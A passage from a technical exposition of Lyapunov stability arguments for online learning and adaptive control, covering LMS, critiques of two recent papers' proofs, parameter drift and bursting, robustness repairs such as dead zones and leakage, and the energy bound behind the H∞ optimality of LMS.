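The new rule also depended less on the other stabilizers. When the researchers removed reward scaling on a task where a four-legged robot learns to walk, the ObGD-based system's score fell from 4,898 to 558, while the new system's fell from 5,513 to 5,423. The new rule was still unstable on one task, in which a simulated finger turns an object, and failed across many runs until the researchers reduced η. They also warn that, because the rule divides by the gradient, it takes a large step where the network is insensitive to its weights, and that step can cause large unintended changes in the predictions for other states.

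## Using the prediction error itself as the Lyapunov function

The function V = ‖θ̃‖² cannot be computed while the learner runs, because θ* is unknown. The prediction error e can be computed on every example. It is also what a user of the learner cares about, and it still makes sense for a neural network, where many settings of the weights may predict equally well. One can therefore take V = ½e², which is zero exactly when the prediction is perfect, and try to prove that every update lowers it. The LMS learner lowers it on the example it has just seen whenever μ‖φ‖² is between 0 and 2.

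The next prediction, however, concerns a different example. Suppose the parameter error is (0.1, 1), the step size is 1, and the feature vectors are (1, 0) and then (0, 1). The first prediction error is 0.1. The update removes it and leaves a parameter error of (0, 1), so the second prediction error is 1. The squared prediction error has risen from 0.01 to 1, while ‖θ̃‖² has fallen from 1.01 to 1. The prediction error rose because the second example depends on a wrong weight that the first example could not correct, not because the first update was faulty. The second update corrects that weight.

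Lyapunov's method needs a state, and the prediction error is not one because its current value does not determine its next value. On the same two examples, a second learner with parameter error (0.1, 0) also starts with a prediction error of 0.1, but its next error is 0 rather than 1. Even a time-varying rule cannot map 0.1 to both 1 and 0, since both learners see the same features at the same times.

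For LMS without noise, the exact relation between successive errors is

e(t+1) = (1 − μ‖φ(t)‖²)e(t) + θ̃(t+1)ᵀ(φ(t+1) − φ(t)).

The second term comes from the change of features and contains the unknown parameter error θ̃. It vanishes if the features never change, which is why V = e² was enough for the one-weight learner whose feature was always 1. If the features change slowly, the term is small only as long as θ̃ stays bounded, and the proof that it does uses ‖θ̃‖².

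Averaging the squared error over all the examples that might arrive only partly solves the problem, because a single update can still raise the average. In the earlier example, an update on the features (1, 2) introduced an error in a previously perfect prediction for (1, −1). If 1% of examples have features (1, 2) and the rest have (1, −1), that update raises the average squared error from 0.09 to about 0.11. With small enough steps the average does fall in expectation, but this is the SGD guarantee again, which requires a fixed distribution of examples.

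In continuous time, the term θ̃ᵀ(dφ/dt) in the earlier formula for de/dt can increase or decrease the squared error. This caused a problem when Gaudio and colleagues tested a published Lyapunov function for accelerated gradient methods, which adds a multiple of the squared prediction error to a term for the weights. Its derivative kept a term in e θ̃ᵀ(dφ/dt), so the proof worked only for constant features. In their simulations with three weights, a continuous version of Nesterov's accelerated method became unstable as the features varied faster. They removed e² from V for their own accelerated algorithm, which keeps two weight vectors, one that moves down the gradient and another that follows the first. Their V is the squared distance between the two vectors plus the squared distance from the first to θ*. With suitable normalization, this V never increases, however the features vary.

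### Errors with their own dynamics

In some systems the error cannot jump when the features do. Suppose that the temperature x of an oven, relative to the room, follows

dx/dt = −kx + θ*ᵀφ,

where k > 0 is known and θ* is not. A state estimator runs a copy of this equation with its current weights, dx̂/dt = −kx̂ + θᵀφ. The error e = x − x̂ then obeys

de/dt = −ke + φᵀθ̃.

A sudden change in φ affects how fast e moves but does not make e jump. With correct weights, e decays to zero at the rate k. The tracking error of a controlled machine can follow the same equation. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) uses a matrix version for tracking, identification and state-estimation errors.

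Even here ½e² is not enough by itself. Its derivative is −ke² + eφᵀθ̃, and if e is zero while the weights are wrong, the error will leave zero. The state of the system is the pair (e, θ̃), so the Lyapunov function has to include both:

V = ½e² + ½‖θ̃‖².

Since θ* is constant, dθ̃/dt = −dθ/dt, and therefore

dV/dt = −ke² + eφᵀθ̃ − θ̃ᵀ(dθ/dt).

The update can cancel the term of unknown sign, as in Lindorff and Carroll's redesign with one unknown gain. Here, dθ/dt = φe cancels it and leaves dV/dt = −ke². If the update includes a gain γ, the only other change needed is to divide ‖θ̃‖² by γ in V.

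For example, let k = 1, let the single feature always be 1, and start with zero error (e = 0) but a weight that is off by 1. The error rises to about 0.55 at time 1.2, then oscillates with decreasing amplitude. During the initial rise, ½e² increases from 0 to 0.15, while V falls from 0.5 to 0.30.

The update has the same form as the gradient flow for regression, but it does not descend the gradient of ½e². The present error accumulated under past weights, so changing the current weights does not change it, and that gradient is zero. Annaswamy and Fradkov give a loss that the update does descend, which in the notation above is d(½e²)/dt + ke² = eφᵀθ̃. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) also points out that the same formula can be justified by a gradient argument when the error is an algebraic function of the weights and by a stability argument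 when the error has dynamics.

The combined function also makes the last step of the proof easier. V bounds both e and θ̃, so if the features are bounded, de/dt is bounded and Barbalat's lemma gives e → 0. The regression proof needed a bound on the features' rate of change as well. In control, the features are often the machine's measured state, which stays bounded when the tracking error is bounded, so the remaining condition tends to hold without a separate assumption.

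The cancellation depends on how quickly changes in the weights affect the measured error. If the designer can measure the whole state, a matrix version of the argument works. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that if only an output is available, the simple update is safe when the link from weights to output error is "strictly positive real", which roughly means that it lags no more than a first-order system like the oven. For slower links, one remedy is to add a computed correction to the error. The corrected error equals θ̃ᵀζ, where ζ is a filtered version of the features, so the problem is a regression again.

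In discrete time, an update proportional to the current error can let the combined V rise. Let e(t+1) = ae(t) + θ̃ᵀφ with a between 0 and 1, and suppose that e(t) = 0 but the weights are wrong, so that θ̃ᵀφ ≠ 0. The update leaves the weights unchanged, the next error is nonzero, and V increases. *Discrete-Time Adaptive Control of a Class of Nonlinear Systems Using High-Order Tuners* (2022) avoids this by waiting for the next measurement and computing ε = e(t+1) − ae(t), here in the scalar case. Since ε equals θ̃ᵀφ, it is an ordinary regression error, and the normalized update can use it with the same parameter-error function as before. The prediction error e is then the output of a stable first-order filter driven by ε. The method is stable for any initial weights, however little the data vary.

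In control problems, V can legitimately leave out e and depend on the parameter error alone, but *Implicit Regularization and Momentum Algorithms in Nonlinearly Parameterized Adaptive Control and Prediction* (2019) warns that the designer must then prove separately that the machine's state stays bounded. Robot controllers still use combined functions. The one in *Three High Performance Global Tracking Composite Adaptive Controllers* (2026) contains position errors, velocity errors, their product, and the parameter error, and the update needs an extra term to cancel the product's contribution to dV/dt.

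### LS-OGD: a classifier under drift

Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov-Stable Adaptive Control for Multimodal Concept Drift*, chose V = ½e² for a classifier that combines text and images, for instance to detect misinformation. Their framework, LS-OGD, adds a controller that adjusts the learning rate η and the fusion weight α when the data drift. The fusion weight is the share of the final score that comes from one kind of input, such as the text, with the rest coming from the other.

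Their main theorem assumes that the drift per step is bounded, that the model has enough capacity, that errors respond smoothly to changes in the weights, and that the controller's adjustments are small. It concludes that the prediction error is uniformly ultimately bounded, and that it converges to zero if the drift stops. Leaving out some small remainders, the proof starts from

e(t+1) = e(t) − ηg(e(t)) + d(t),

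where ηg is the effect of the learning step on the error and d is the effect of drift. It then assumes that e·g(e) ≥ l₁e² and |g(e)| ≤ l₂|e| for some positive l₁ and l₂.

Together, those two inequalities imply that, for η up to 1/l₂, each learning step removes at least a fraction ηl₁ of the error that will be measured on the next example. Without drift, this already gives exponential convergence, so the Lyapunov function adds little to the proof. Pan and colleagues derive the first inequality from their capacity assumption, but that assumption guarantees only that good weights exist, not that a gradient step will move towards them.

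The learner with parameter error (0.1, 1) has enough capacity and a fixed target relation, yet its prediction error rises from 0.1 to 1 when the features change. To fit this into the recursion, d must be 1, which counts an ordinary change of features as drift. d can be defined this way, but bounding it then requires a bound on θ̃, which ½e² does not provide, and the guarantee of zero error applies only once the examples stop varying.

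The capacity assumption is also too weak for the conclusion. It ensures only that the model can reach the minimum error for each fixed relation, and that minimum may be above zero. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, no weights can achieve a long-run error rate below 10%. At the best weights the average gradient is zero, so learning no longer changes the average error, but the inequality requires that error to keep shrinking.

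The algebra also contains a mistake. Expanding V produces a drift term e·d, which wrongly gains a factor of η in the final bound. Take l₁ = l₂ = 1, η = 0.01 and a constant drift of 0.01. The recursion is then e(t+1) = 0.99e(t) + 0.01, which settles at 1. According to the printed bound, V falls whenever e is above about 0.01, but from e = 0.5 the next error is 0.505, so V rises. The scalar example in the paper's appendix gives the right scale for the region, the largest drift divided by ηλ, where λ measures how effective a learning step is. The hand-worked bound for the one-weight learner has the same ratio of target movement to step size. If we accept the recursion, the error is still bounded, but the region grows as the learning rate shrinks.

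The result about the fusion weight is easier to defend. The controller compares the estimated errors of the two kinds of input and moves α away from the worse one by k_α times the difference, keeping α between 0 and 1. If the text is worse by at least a fixed gap at every step, α reaches 0 in at most α/(k_α × gap) steps, rounded up, where α is the starting value. With errors of 0.8 for text and 0.2 for images and k_α = 0.05, α drops by 0.03 per step, so it falls from 0.5 to 0 in 17 steps, after which the system relies on images alone. Any persistent gap therefore drives the weaker input's weight to 0, even if that input could still have improved the joint prediction, whereas Pan and colleagues expect a partly degraded input to keep some weight under their update rule.

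The experiment used a version of the misinformation dataset M3A with 708,425 real and 340,150 fake items. The researchers trained the classifier for 1,000 steps on items from 2014 and earlier, then ran it for 3,000 steps on later items. They corrupted the later images with compression, noise and blur, and the later texts by replacing keywords and adding a fixed phrase. The measured error was 1 minus the accuracy. The controller compared recent accuracy with earlier accuracy inside a window of 100 steps. It multiplied the learning rate by 1.5 after a relative drop of more than 70% and divided it by 1.5 after a drop between 20% and 70%. So if accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, the controller slowed learning down, although the general method described in the paper speeds learning up when errors rise.

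LS-OGD's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fluctuated but stayed far above the comparison model's, which was close to zero. However, the comparison model had stopped learning after the first 1,000 steps. Pan and colleagues' slides describe it as having a fixed learning rate and fixed fusion, but the paper's appendix specifies frozen parameters. A classifier that kept training at a constant learning rate might also have recovered, so the experiment does not isolate the controller's contribution. A model with an F1 score near zero can also still be fairly accurate, since labelling every item real would score zero at detecting fakes but be right on 68% of the dataset.

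The experiment also did not test whether the system can find the faulty input by itself, because the controller received information about which kind of input the researchers had corrupted. The plots of bounded error are weak support for the theorem, since the error is 1 minus accuracy and can never exceed 1. The theorem would have to give a region smaller than that to be informative, but it states only that some region exists. The learning rate could go as low as 10⁻⁷, where the ratio from the scalar example is large unless the drift is very small.

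Pan and colleagues defend ½e² as an intuitive measure of the error's "energy" and small controller gains as a common condition in adaptive control. They argue for the approach on the grounds that ordinary fine-tuning under drift has no guarantee. They acknowledge several limits. The controller needs correct labels while the system is in use, which they suggest replacing with weak signals such as clicks, or with the disagreement among several models. It also needs reliable drift detection and separate error estimates for text and images, which are hard to get when both drift together. The thresholds and gains may also need careful tuning for each dataset.

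### Online Active Learning: zero error and the wrong weights

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the same energy, ½‖e‖², in *End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems*. Their network compresses a stream of sensor data, such as a car's camera images, reconstructs the signal, and uses the reconstruction error to correct all its layers while it runs. The update is dθ/dt = λJe, where J, the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights, replaces φ.

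Shen and colleagues correctly observe that the updates stop when the error is zero, and that zero error imposes only one equation per output on a very large number of weights. For example, if the network ŷ = w₂w₁x is trained to match 6x, any pair of weights whose product is 6 predicts perfectly, including (2, 3) and (1, 6). As in the linear case, a vanishing prediction error therefore does not show that the weights converge. Shen and colleagues propose two remedies, sufficiently varied data (persistence of excitation) and a damping term on the weights.

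Their proof uses the combined function, ½‖e‖² plus the squared parameter errors of all layers, each divided by twice its learning rate. The cross terms cancel just as they do for the oven. The trouble lies in the equation for the error. Near the ideal weights e = Jᵀθ̃, so the product rule gives

de/dt = Jᵀ(dθ̃/dt) + (dJ/dt)ᵀθ̃.

Shen and colleagues replace the second term with a damping term −Ke. The second term is the network's version of θ̃ᵀ(dφ/dt), which lets the squared error rise when the features change. When they collect the equations into a matrix, they also write Jᵀθ̃ where Jᵀ(dθ̃/dt) should be. The result, de/dt = −Ke + Jᵀθ̃, is the oven's equation, for which the cancellation is valid, but a network that computes a fresh prediction from each input does not follow it. Shen and colleagues describe K as non-essential, but because Jᵀθ̃ = e, setting K to zero gives de/dt = e, and the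 error grows exponentially.

The damping of the weights has a similar problem. The update contains −κθ, which pulls the weights towards zero, while the proof contains −κθ̃, which pulls them towards θ*. The two agree only if θ* is zero. With one weight, a feature of 1, θ* = 2, λ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the weight settles at 2/1.1 ≈ 1.82 and the prediction error at 0.18, although according to the proof both the prediction error and the parameter error vanish. In a simplified case, Shen and colleagues derive a decay rate of 2κ for the energy in the parameter errors. This rate does not depend on the data, which implies that the weights would converge to their correct values even if every input were blank.

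They add a theorem that the ideal weights are unique if the activation functions are strictly monotonic and the Jacobian of each layer never vanishes or changes sign. The network w₂w₁x meets these conditions for positive weights and inputs, yet infinitely many weight pairs fit the target perfectly. Each weight is unique when the other is held fixed, but when both can vary, an increase in one can be offset by a decrease in the other. Requiring varied data does not make the weights unique, because the pairs (2, 3) and (1, 6) give the same output for every input.

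The single-node part of the proof needs only small repairs. Shen and colleagues take ŷ = f(θᵀx), where the slope of f stays between two positive limits and the target comes from a node of the same form, and use V = ‖θ̃‖²/(2λ). Because f is increasing, e has the same sign as θ̃ᵀx, so V falls at a rate of at least L²(θ̃ᵀx)², where L is the smallest slope. The prediction error then tends to zero if the inputs and their rates of change are bounded. This extends the basic proof from a weighted sum to a weighted sum passed through f, using the parameter error as the state.

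Shen and colleagues describe their results as analytical and say that experiments are still needed. They plan to run the network on continuous sensor streams, check whether natural data are varied enough, and measure how the damping trades off learned structure against speed of adaptation.

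## Noise and model error: from convergence to bounded error

Real data rarely satisfy realizability, the first premise of the LMS proof. Sensors add noise, people mislabel examples, and the true relation may not be a weighted sum of the features. The target is then y = θ*ᵀφ + v, where the disturbance v is whatever the best weights θ* cannot predict.

Model error may not average out the way random noise does. Suppose the target is x² for inputs between 0 and 1 and the features are 1 and x, so the learner can only fit a straight line. The line with the smallest maximum error is x − 1/8, which leaves a disturbance v = x² − x + 1/8 of size at most 1/8. Near x = 1 the disturbance is always positive, so if the inputs stay there, averaging over examples does not remove it. A Lyapunov proof can treat noise and model error alike because it needs only a bound on the size of v.

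### One update with a disturbance

The prediction error is now e = θ̃ᵀφ + v, so the basic proof's formula for the change in V = ‖θ̃‖² becomes

V⁺ − V = −2μe(e − v) + μ²e²‖φ‖².

If μ‖φ‖² ≤ 1, the last term is at most μe², and so

V⁺ − V ≤ −μe² + 2μev = μv² − μ(e − v)².

The quantity e − v is the part of the error that comes from wrong weights. V is sure to fall when this part is larger in magnitude than the disturbance v, but the learner observes only their sum, e. If |v| ≤ 0.1, an error of 0.25 contains at least 0.15 from the weights, so the update reduces V. An error of 0.15 might contain only 0.05 from the weights, in which case the update may increase V. V is sure to fall only when |e| > 2|v|.

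A disturbance can move the weights away from θ* even when they start there. In the earlier example with θ* = (1, 1), φ = (1, 2) and μ = 0.1, suppose the learner starts at (1, 1) and a disturbance raises the target from 3 to 3.5. The error is 0.5, so the weights move to (1.05, 1.1) and V rises from 0 to 0.0125. The inequality bounds this rise by 0.025.

For the learner with one weight and a feature that is always 1, the inequality gives a satisfactory result. If |v| is at most Δ, V can rise only while |θ̃| is below Δ, and with μ ≤ 1 no update can take the weight error from inside that range to outside it. In the long run, the weight error is therefore at most about Δ and the prediction error at most about 2Δ. If the target holds v at Δ for long enough and then switches it to −Δ, the prediction error comes arbitrarily close to 2Δ, so no proof could establish more than boundedness here.

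The argument fails with two or more weights. V can rise whenever |θ̃ᵀφ| < |v|, and the parameter errors that satisfy this condition form a strip that extends without bound perpendicular to φ. The strip contains arbitrarily large errors, so V can rise however large it already is.

### Weights that grow without limit

Suppose a learner has two weights, starts at their correct values and uses μ = 1. Every feature vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the current parameter error, and the disturbance is always 0.1. The parameter error then has no effect on the prediction, so the prediction error is exactly 0.1 and the update moves the weights by 0.1 at right angles to the parameter error. By Pythagoras, ‖θ̃‖² grows by 0.01 per step, the most that the inequality allows. ‖θ̃‖ is 10 after 10,000 steps and 100 after a million, although the prediction error is 0.1 at every step.

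These data can be generated without observing the learner. The feature vector keeps turning in one direction, by an angle per step that shrinks roughly like 1/√t. If a feature vector points along the parameter error after 10,000 steps, the prediction is wrong by 10.1. The update on that example reduces ‖θ̃‖ to 0.1, and the drift can start again.

The weights can diverge even when the disturbance dies out. A textbook example from *Robust Adaptive Control* (1996), by Ioannou and Sun, has a single weight that follows the gradient flow dθ/dt = φe from θ(0) = 1. The correct weight is 2, the feature is φ = (1+t)^(−1/2), and the disturbance is

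v = (1+t)^(−1/4) · (5/4 − 2(1+t)^(−1/4)).

The target is 2φ + v, and the second part of v cancels 2φ, which leaves y = (5/4)(1+t)^(−1/4). The solution is θ = (1+t)^(1/4). Its prediction θφ is (1+t)^(−1/4), so the error is e = (1/4)(1+t)^(−1/4). Then φe = (1/4)(1+t)^(−3/4), which is the derivative of θ.

| Time t | Feature φ | Disturbance v | Prediction error e | Weight θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
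| 15 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 255 | 0.0625 | 0.188 | 0.0625 | 4 |
| 9,999 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.025 | 10 |
| 99,999,999 | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.0025 | 100 |

The weight reaches its correct value at time 15 and keeps growing, because the feature shrinks faster than the target and an exact fit requires an ever larger weight. Anyone monitoring only the prediction error would see steady improvement, but at time 9,999 an input with φ = 1 would produce a prediction of 10, while the correct weight gives 2.

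### Drift and bursting in control

Gibson and Acharya (2025), in *Regret Analysis*, recall that an experimental X-15 aircraft whose controller tuned its gains by heuristic rules crashed in 1967, and that decades of work on robust adaptive control followed. Lyapunov redesign replaced the heuristics with proofs, but those proofs covered only unknown parameters. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that researchers then realized the new algorithms could not handle bounded disturbances or unmodelled dynamics, meaning behaviour of the machine that the model omits. The earliest remedy they list is Egardt's, from 1979.

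In the best-known warning, published in 1982 and 1985, Rohrs and colleagues showed in simulations that small delays and fast vibrations, which real machines always contain and no model includes, could destabilize the standard adaptive controllers. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) describes their counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. In *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control*, Ioannou and Kokotovic (1984) distinguished five mechanisms of instability, the first being parameter drift. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) noted that feedback systems with fixed parameters do not show this kind of slow instability.

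Annaswamy and Fradkov explain the drift as integrator windup. The weight is a running total of error times signal, so a disturbance that keeps contributing in one direction can make the total grow without bound. Karafyllis and Krstic (2024) give a simple example in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*. A quantity y grows on its own at an unknown rate θ, and a controller pushes it back towards zero with a force that increases with an estimate θ̂. The update is dθ̂/dt = Γy², where Γ is the gain. Since y² is never negative, θ̂ can only rise. Without a disturbance, y settles at zero and θ̂ stops rising. Under a disturbance of 2 sin(πt), y never stays at zero, so θ̂ grows forever and the control force slowly grows with it. In the simulations of *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024), the estimates also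 grew without bound while the regulated outputs stayed close to their targets.

Drift becomes visible as bursting, in which long quiet periods alternate with short episodes of large error. Annaswamy and Fradkov give an example in which y(t+1) = ay(t) + bu(t), with a and b unknown, and the controller sets u = −θ₁y + θ₂ to hold y at 1. If a = 0.5 and b = 1, the right weights are θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = 1, but any pair with θ₂ − θ₁ = 0.5 also keeps y at 1 once it is there. Noise can move both weights along this line while the output looks perfect. At θ₁ = 1.6 and θ₂ = 2.1, each step multiplies any deviation from 1 by −1.1, so without further updates a deviation of 0.01 would reach 0.97 after 48 steps. The oscillation supplies the varied data that the quiet period lacked, so the learner recovers a good pair of weights and the output settles until drift causes another burst.

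Bursts can occur in many algorithms, including outside control. In *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, Tsakalis (1997) constructed a scenario that applies to a wide class of parameter estimators when the data are not varied enough, and used it to derive a lower bound on the worst error these algorithms can produce. One remedy is therefore sufficiently varied data, which also bears on when the weights converge, while the other remedies change the update.

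### The dead zone

Four changes to the update became standard. In the table, z = θ + μφe is the result of an ordinary LMS step.

| Repair | New weights | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | z if \|e\| > 2Δ, otherwise θ | a limit Δ on the disturbance |
| Projection | z if ‖z‖ ≤ M, otherwise Mz/‖z‖ | a limit M on ‖θ*‖ |
| σ-modification | (1 − μσ)z | a leakage rate σ |
| e-modification | z − μσ\|e\|θ | a leakage rate σ |

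The one-step inequality leads to the dead zone, a rule under which the learner updates only when |e| > 2Δ. Every update then lowers V by at least μ|e|(|e| − 2Δ), so V never rises. The slow drift in the example with the turning feature vector cannot begin, because its errors of 0.1 are below the threshold of 0.2. With V(0) = 1, μ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.1, each error above 0.3 lowers V by more than 0.003, so at most 333 such errors can occur.

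Dead zones predate the drift problem in control. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace learning algorithms that use them to Yakubovich's work on pattern recognition in the 1960s. *Adaptive Control* (2024) recommends a dead zone for bounded disturbances that have no statistical model. Its version compares Δ with the error after the update, which is smaller than the error before it. The two tests agree when an update removes half of the error.

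The dead zone stops learning while errors of up to 2Δ remain, even if further updates would have removed them. In the textbook example above, the disturbance reaches 0.75 in size. A dead zone wide enough for it would prevent all updates, because the error never exceeds 0.4 with the weight fixed at 1. If the designer sets Δ too low, the guarantee no longer holds. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) points out that in neural-network control the threshold depends on bounds for the network's approximation error and for the machine's response to control, and the designer may know neither.

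### Projection

Projection keeps the weights inside a ball of radius M around zero. Updates that stay inside the ball are unchanged, and any update that would leave it is moved to the nearest point on its surface. If the ball contains θ*, this correction cannot increase the distance to θ*, because at the projected point the directions to the unprojected point and to θ* form an angle of at least 90°. The one-step inequality therefore holds after projection. Without a disturbance, V still never rises and the prediction errors tend to zero, so projection adds no bias.

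With a disturbance, the weights can drift until they reach the surface of the ball, and the only guarantee is ‖θ̃‖ ≤ M + ‖θ*‖. In the textbook example, a limit of M = 10 would hold the weight at 10, five times its correct value, from time 9,999 onwards. Choosing M too small is worse. If θ* = 2 and M = 1, and the feature is always 1, then the weight can never exceed 1 and the error never falls below 1.

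*Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports experiments in which projection prevented drift. It uses a softened version that lets the weights slightly exceed the limit M, up to a hard bound of M√(1 + ε) for a small tolerance ε. But it found no well-defined procedure for choosing M. One suggestion is to first run several experiments without projection, and so without its protection against drift, to observe how far the weights move.

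### σ-modification

Leakage needs no limit on either the disturbance or the weights. After each step the learner shrinks all its weights slightly towards zero. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, Ioannou and Kokotovic introduced this repair, and Gibson and Acharya observe that the same term appears in gradient descent on a loss with an L2 penalty, the familiar regularization of machine learning. (The σ here is a rate of leakage, unrelated to the noise level σ in Jin and colleagues' bound.)

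The leak turns the parameter error into a weighted average of two vectors:

θ̃⁺ = (1 − μσ)(θ* − z) + μσθ*.

The squared length of an average is at most the average of the squared lengths. By the one-step inequality, ‖θ* − z‖² is at most V + μΔ². Hence

V⁺ ≤ (1 − μσ)(V + μΔ²) + μσ‖θ*‖².

This recursion has the same form as the one for the one-weight learner with a moving target. Whatever V was at the start, the excess over the limit shrinks by the factor 1 − μσ at every step, and the limit is ‖θ*‖² + (1 − μσ)Δ²/σ. The parameter error is therefore uniformly ultimately bounded, and after a finite time

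‖θ̃‖² ≤ ‖θ*‖² + Δ²/σ.

Leakage stops the drift. In the example with the turning feature vector, if the correct weights are zero and σ = 0.0001, the bound on ‖θ̃‖ is 10, and the actual drift levels off at about 7.

The leak biases the weights even when there is no disturbance. In continuous time, with one weight and a constant feature, the weight settles at θ*φ²/(φ² + σ), where the error correction balances the leak. With φ = 1 and σ = 0.01, it falls short of its correct value by only 1%. With φ = 0.1, it reaches only half that value, so the bias is largest for features with small values. If a feature stops appearing, its weight decays toward zero. With μσ = 0.001, about 63% of the weight is gone after 1,000 updates.

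In control, the bias can keep a system from settling at zero. Karafyllis and Krstic add leakage to their example, so that dθ̂/dt = Γy² − σθ̂, and simulate it with a growth rate of θ = 3. When y is near zero, the estimate decays until the control is too weak and y grows again. At equilibrium, y must be large enough for Γy² to offset the leakage. With their gain of 10 and leakage rate of 0.5, y settles at 0.31 or −0.31, although no disturbance acts on the system.

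Gibson and Acharya analyse a switching version that leaks only when the weights are outside a known region containing θ*, which avoids the steady bias as long as they stay inside. Their proof requires that shrinking weights outside the region also moves them towards θ*. This holds for a ball around zero, but they state the result for any bounded convex region, and the condition can fail for some of these. For example, if the region is the interval from 5 to 6 and the weight is 4.9, the leak moves the weight further from θ*.

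### e-modification

Constant leakage keeps shrinking the weights even when the predictions are perfect. The e-modification therefore makes the leakage proportional to |e|, so that it vanishes with the error. *Scalability Concept for Predictable Closed-Loop Response of Adaptive Controllers* (2014) presents the e-modification as the σ-modification with a time-varying damping coefficient.

For the continuous version, dθ/dt = γ(φe − σ|e|θ), take V = ‖θ̃‖²/(2γ). Then

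dV/dt ≤ −|e| · (|e| − Δ + σ‖θ̃‖(‖θ̃‖ − ‖θ*‖)).

The last term in the bracket grows with the square of the parameter error, so V cannot rise once ‖θ̃‖ is large enough. With ‖θ*‖ = 2, Δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, that happens beyond about 2.41, so the parameter error never exceeds the larger of this value and its starting value. A large initial error need not shrink, as it would with constant leakage, because the weights do not move when e is zero.

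Without a disturbance, perfect predictions are now an equilibrium, but there can be another. With one weight, a positive feature φ and a positive θ*, the update also stops at θ = φ/σ if that value is below θ*. Suppose θ* = 2, σ = 0.1 and the weight starts at zero. If φ = 1, the weight converges to 2, because φ/σ = 10 is above θ*. If φ = 0.1, the weight converges to φ/σ = 1, which leaves a permanent prediction error of 0.1. With constant leakage at the same rate, the weight would settle farther from θ* in both cases, at about 1.82 and 0.18.

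### How large the bound is

The bound for the σ-modification contains ‖θ*‖² for every choice of σ. The table uses ‖θ*‖ = 2, Δ = 0.1 and μ = 0.1. Its last column gives the actual shortfall for a single weight with a feature of 1 and no disturbance.

| Leakage σ | Long-run bound on ‖θ̃‖ | Updates to halve the excess in V | Actual bias without disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 69 | 0.18 |
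| 0.01 | 2.24 | 693 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 10.2 | 69,000 | 0.0002 |

A learner that starts at zero and never updates has a parameter error of exactly 2, so every bound in the table is worse than the error of not learning at all. The bounds are valid, but the learner may do far better than they guarantee. They are this large because the proof assumes nothing about the features. If the features were all zero, the leak would shrink the weights to zero and the parameter error would be 2. Any smaller bound needs a condition on the data or a better centre for the leak. Shrinking towards a prior guess θ₀ instead of zero replaces ‖θ*‖² with ‖θ* − θ₀‖² in the bound. Such bounds are usually even larger for deep networks.

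The analysis by Karafyllis and Krstic has the same weakness. For their simulated system without a disturbance, their upper bound on the combined size of y and the parameter error is 3, while the actual value at equilibrium is 1.09. Cutting the leakage rate from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces the equilibrium value of y from 0.31 to 0.10 but leaves the bound at 3. They stress that the bias is real and that the designer cannot know its size in advance because it depends on the unknown θ. For a scalar system, they describe a controller that avoids this problem by combining a dead zone, an update rate that falls as the parameter estimate grows, and extra damping. It brings y within a margin that the designer chooses, whatever the value of θ. The controller does this by pushing harder against the disturbance, which a predictor cannot do when the disturbance is part of the target.

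Doubling the disturbance quadruples the term Δ²/σ. The step size cancels out of that term because each update can add up to μΔ² to V, while the leak removes a fraction μσ of V. A smaller step therefore slows the approach to the bound without lowering the bound. If the designer instead fixes the fraction removed per update at β, the disturbance term is at most μΔ²/β, so halving the step size halves this limit.

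These are worst-case figures, and random noise causes smaller errors. Jin and colleagues' bound for arbitrary bounded noise has a noise term that does not depend on the step size μ. For noise that averages to zero, they proved a sharper bound whose noise term shrinks in proportion to √μ. In the learner with one weight and a feature of 1, if v is +0.1 or −0.1 at random, the typical weight error is about 0.033 at μ = 0.2 and 0.007 at μ = 0.01. If v is always +0.1, the weight settles 0.1 too high at either step size.

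## Worst-case guarantees and deliberately corrupted data

Some disturbances are deliberate, as when a seller posts fake reviews to a recommendation system or a spammer sends messages designed to mislead a filter that learns from them. A guarantee for such data streams must hold for every sequence of disturbances, including the most harmful one.

### The energy bound

Such a guarantee follows from adding up the one-step inequality for LMS, V⁺ − V ≤ μv² − μ(e − v)², which holds whenever μ‖φ‖² ≤ 1. The quantity e − v, the part of the error that comes from wrong weights, can be called the clean error. When we add the inequality over T examples, every value of V cancels except the first and the last:

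V(T)/μ + Σ(e − v)² ≤ V(0)/μ + Σv².

Since V(T) is nonnegative, Σ(e − v)² ≤ V(0)/μ + Σv². Engineers call the sum of a signal's squared values its energy. The energy of the clean errors, e − v, is at most the energy of the disturbances, v, plus the constant V(0)/μ, which accounts for the error in the starting weights.

If the disturbances have finite total energy, the clean errors tend to zero and the weights stay bounded. A disturbance can tend to zero and still have infinite total energy. In the textbook example from the previous section, where the weight grows forever, the disturbance v shrinks roughly like t^(−1/4), so v² shrinks roughly like t^(−1/2), and the sum of v² over time is infinite.

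Like the bound in the basic proof, this bound does not limit when the errors occur. In the earlier example with the turning feature vector, the clean error is zero for a million steps, while disturbances with a total energy of 10,000 move the weights a distance of 100 from their correct values. If the next feature vector points along the parameter error, the clean error is 100 and its square is 10,000, so the energy bound holds with near equality.

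### H∞ optimality

*H∞ optimality of the LMS algorithm* (Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath, 1996) showed that no learner can guarantee a smaller ratio of energies than LMS. LMS, which engineers had long regarded as a rough approximation to least squares, exactly solves a different problem, minimizing the largest possible energy gain.

The H∞ norm of a system is the largest ratio of output size to input size over all inputs of finite energy, where size is the square root of energy. For LMS, the input consists of the disturbances and the initial parameter error, which contributes energy V(0)/μ, and the output is the sequence of clean errors. The energy bound implies that LMS has an H∞ norm of at most 1.

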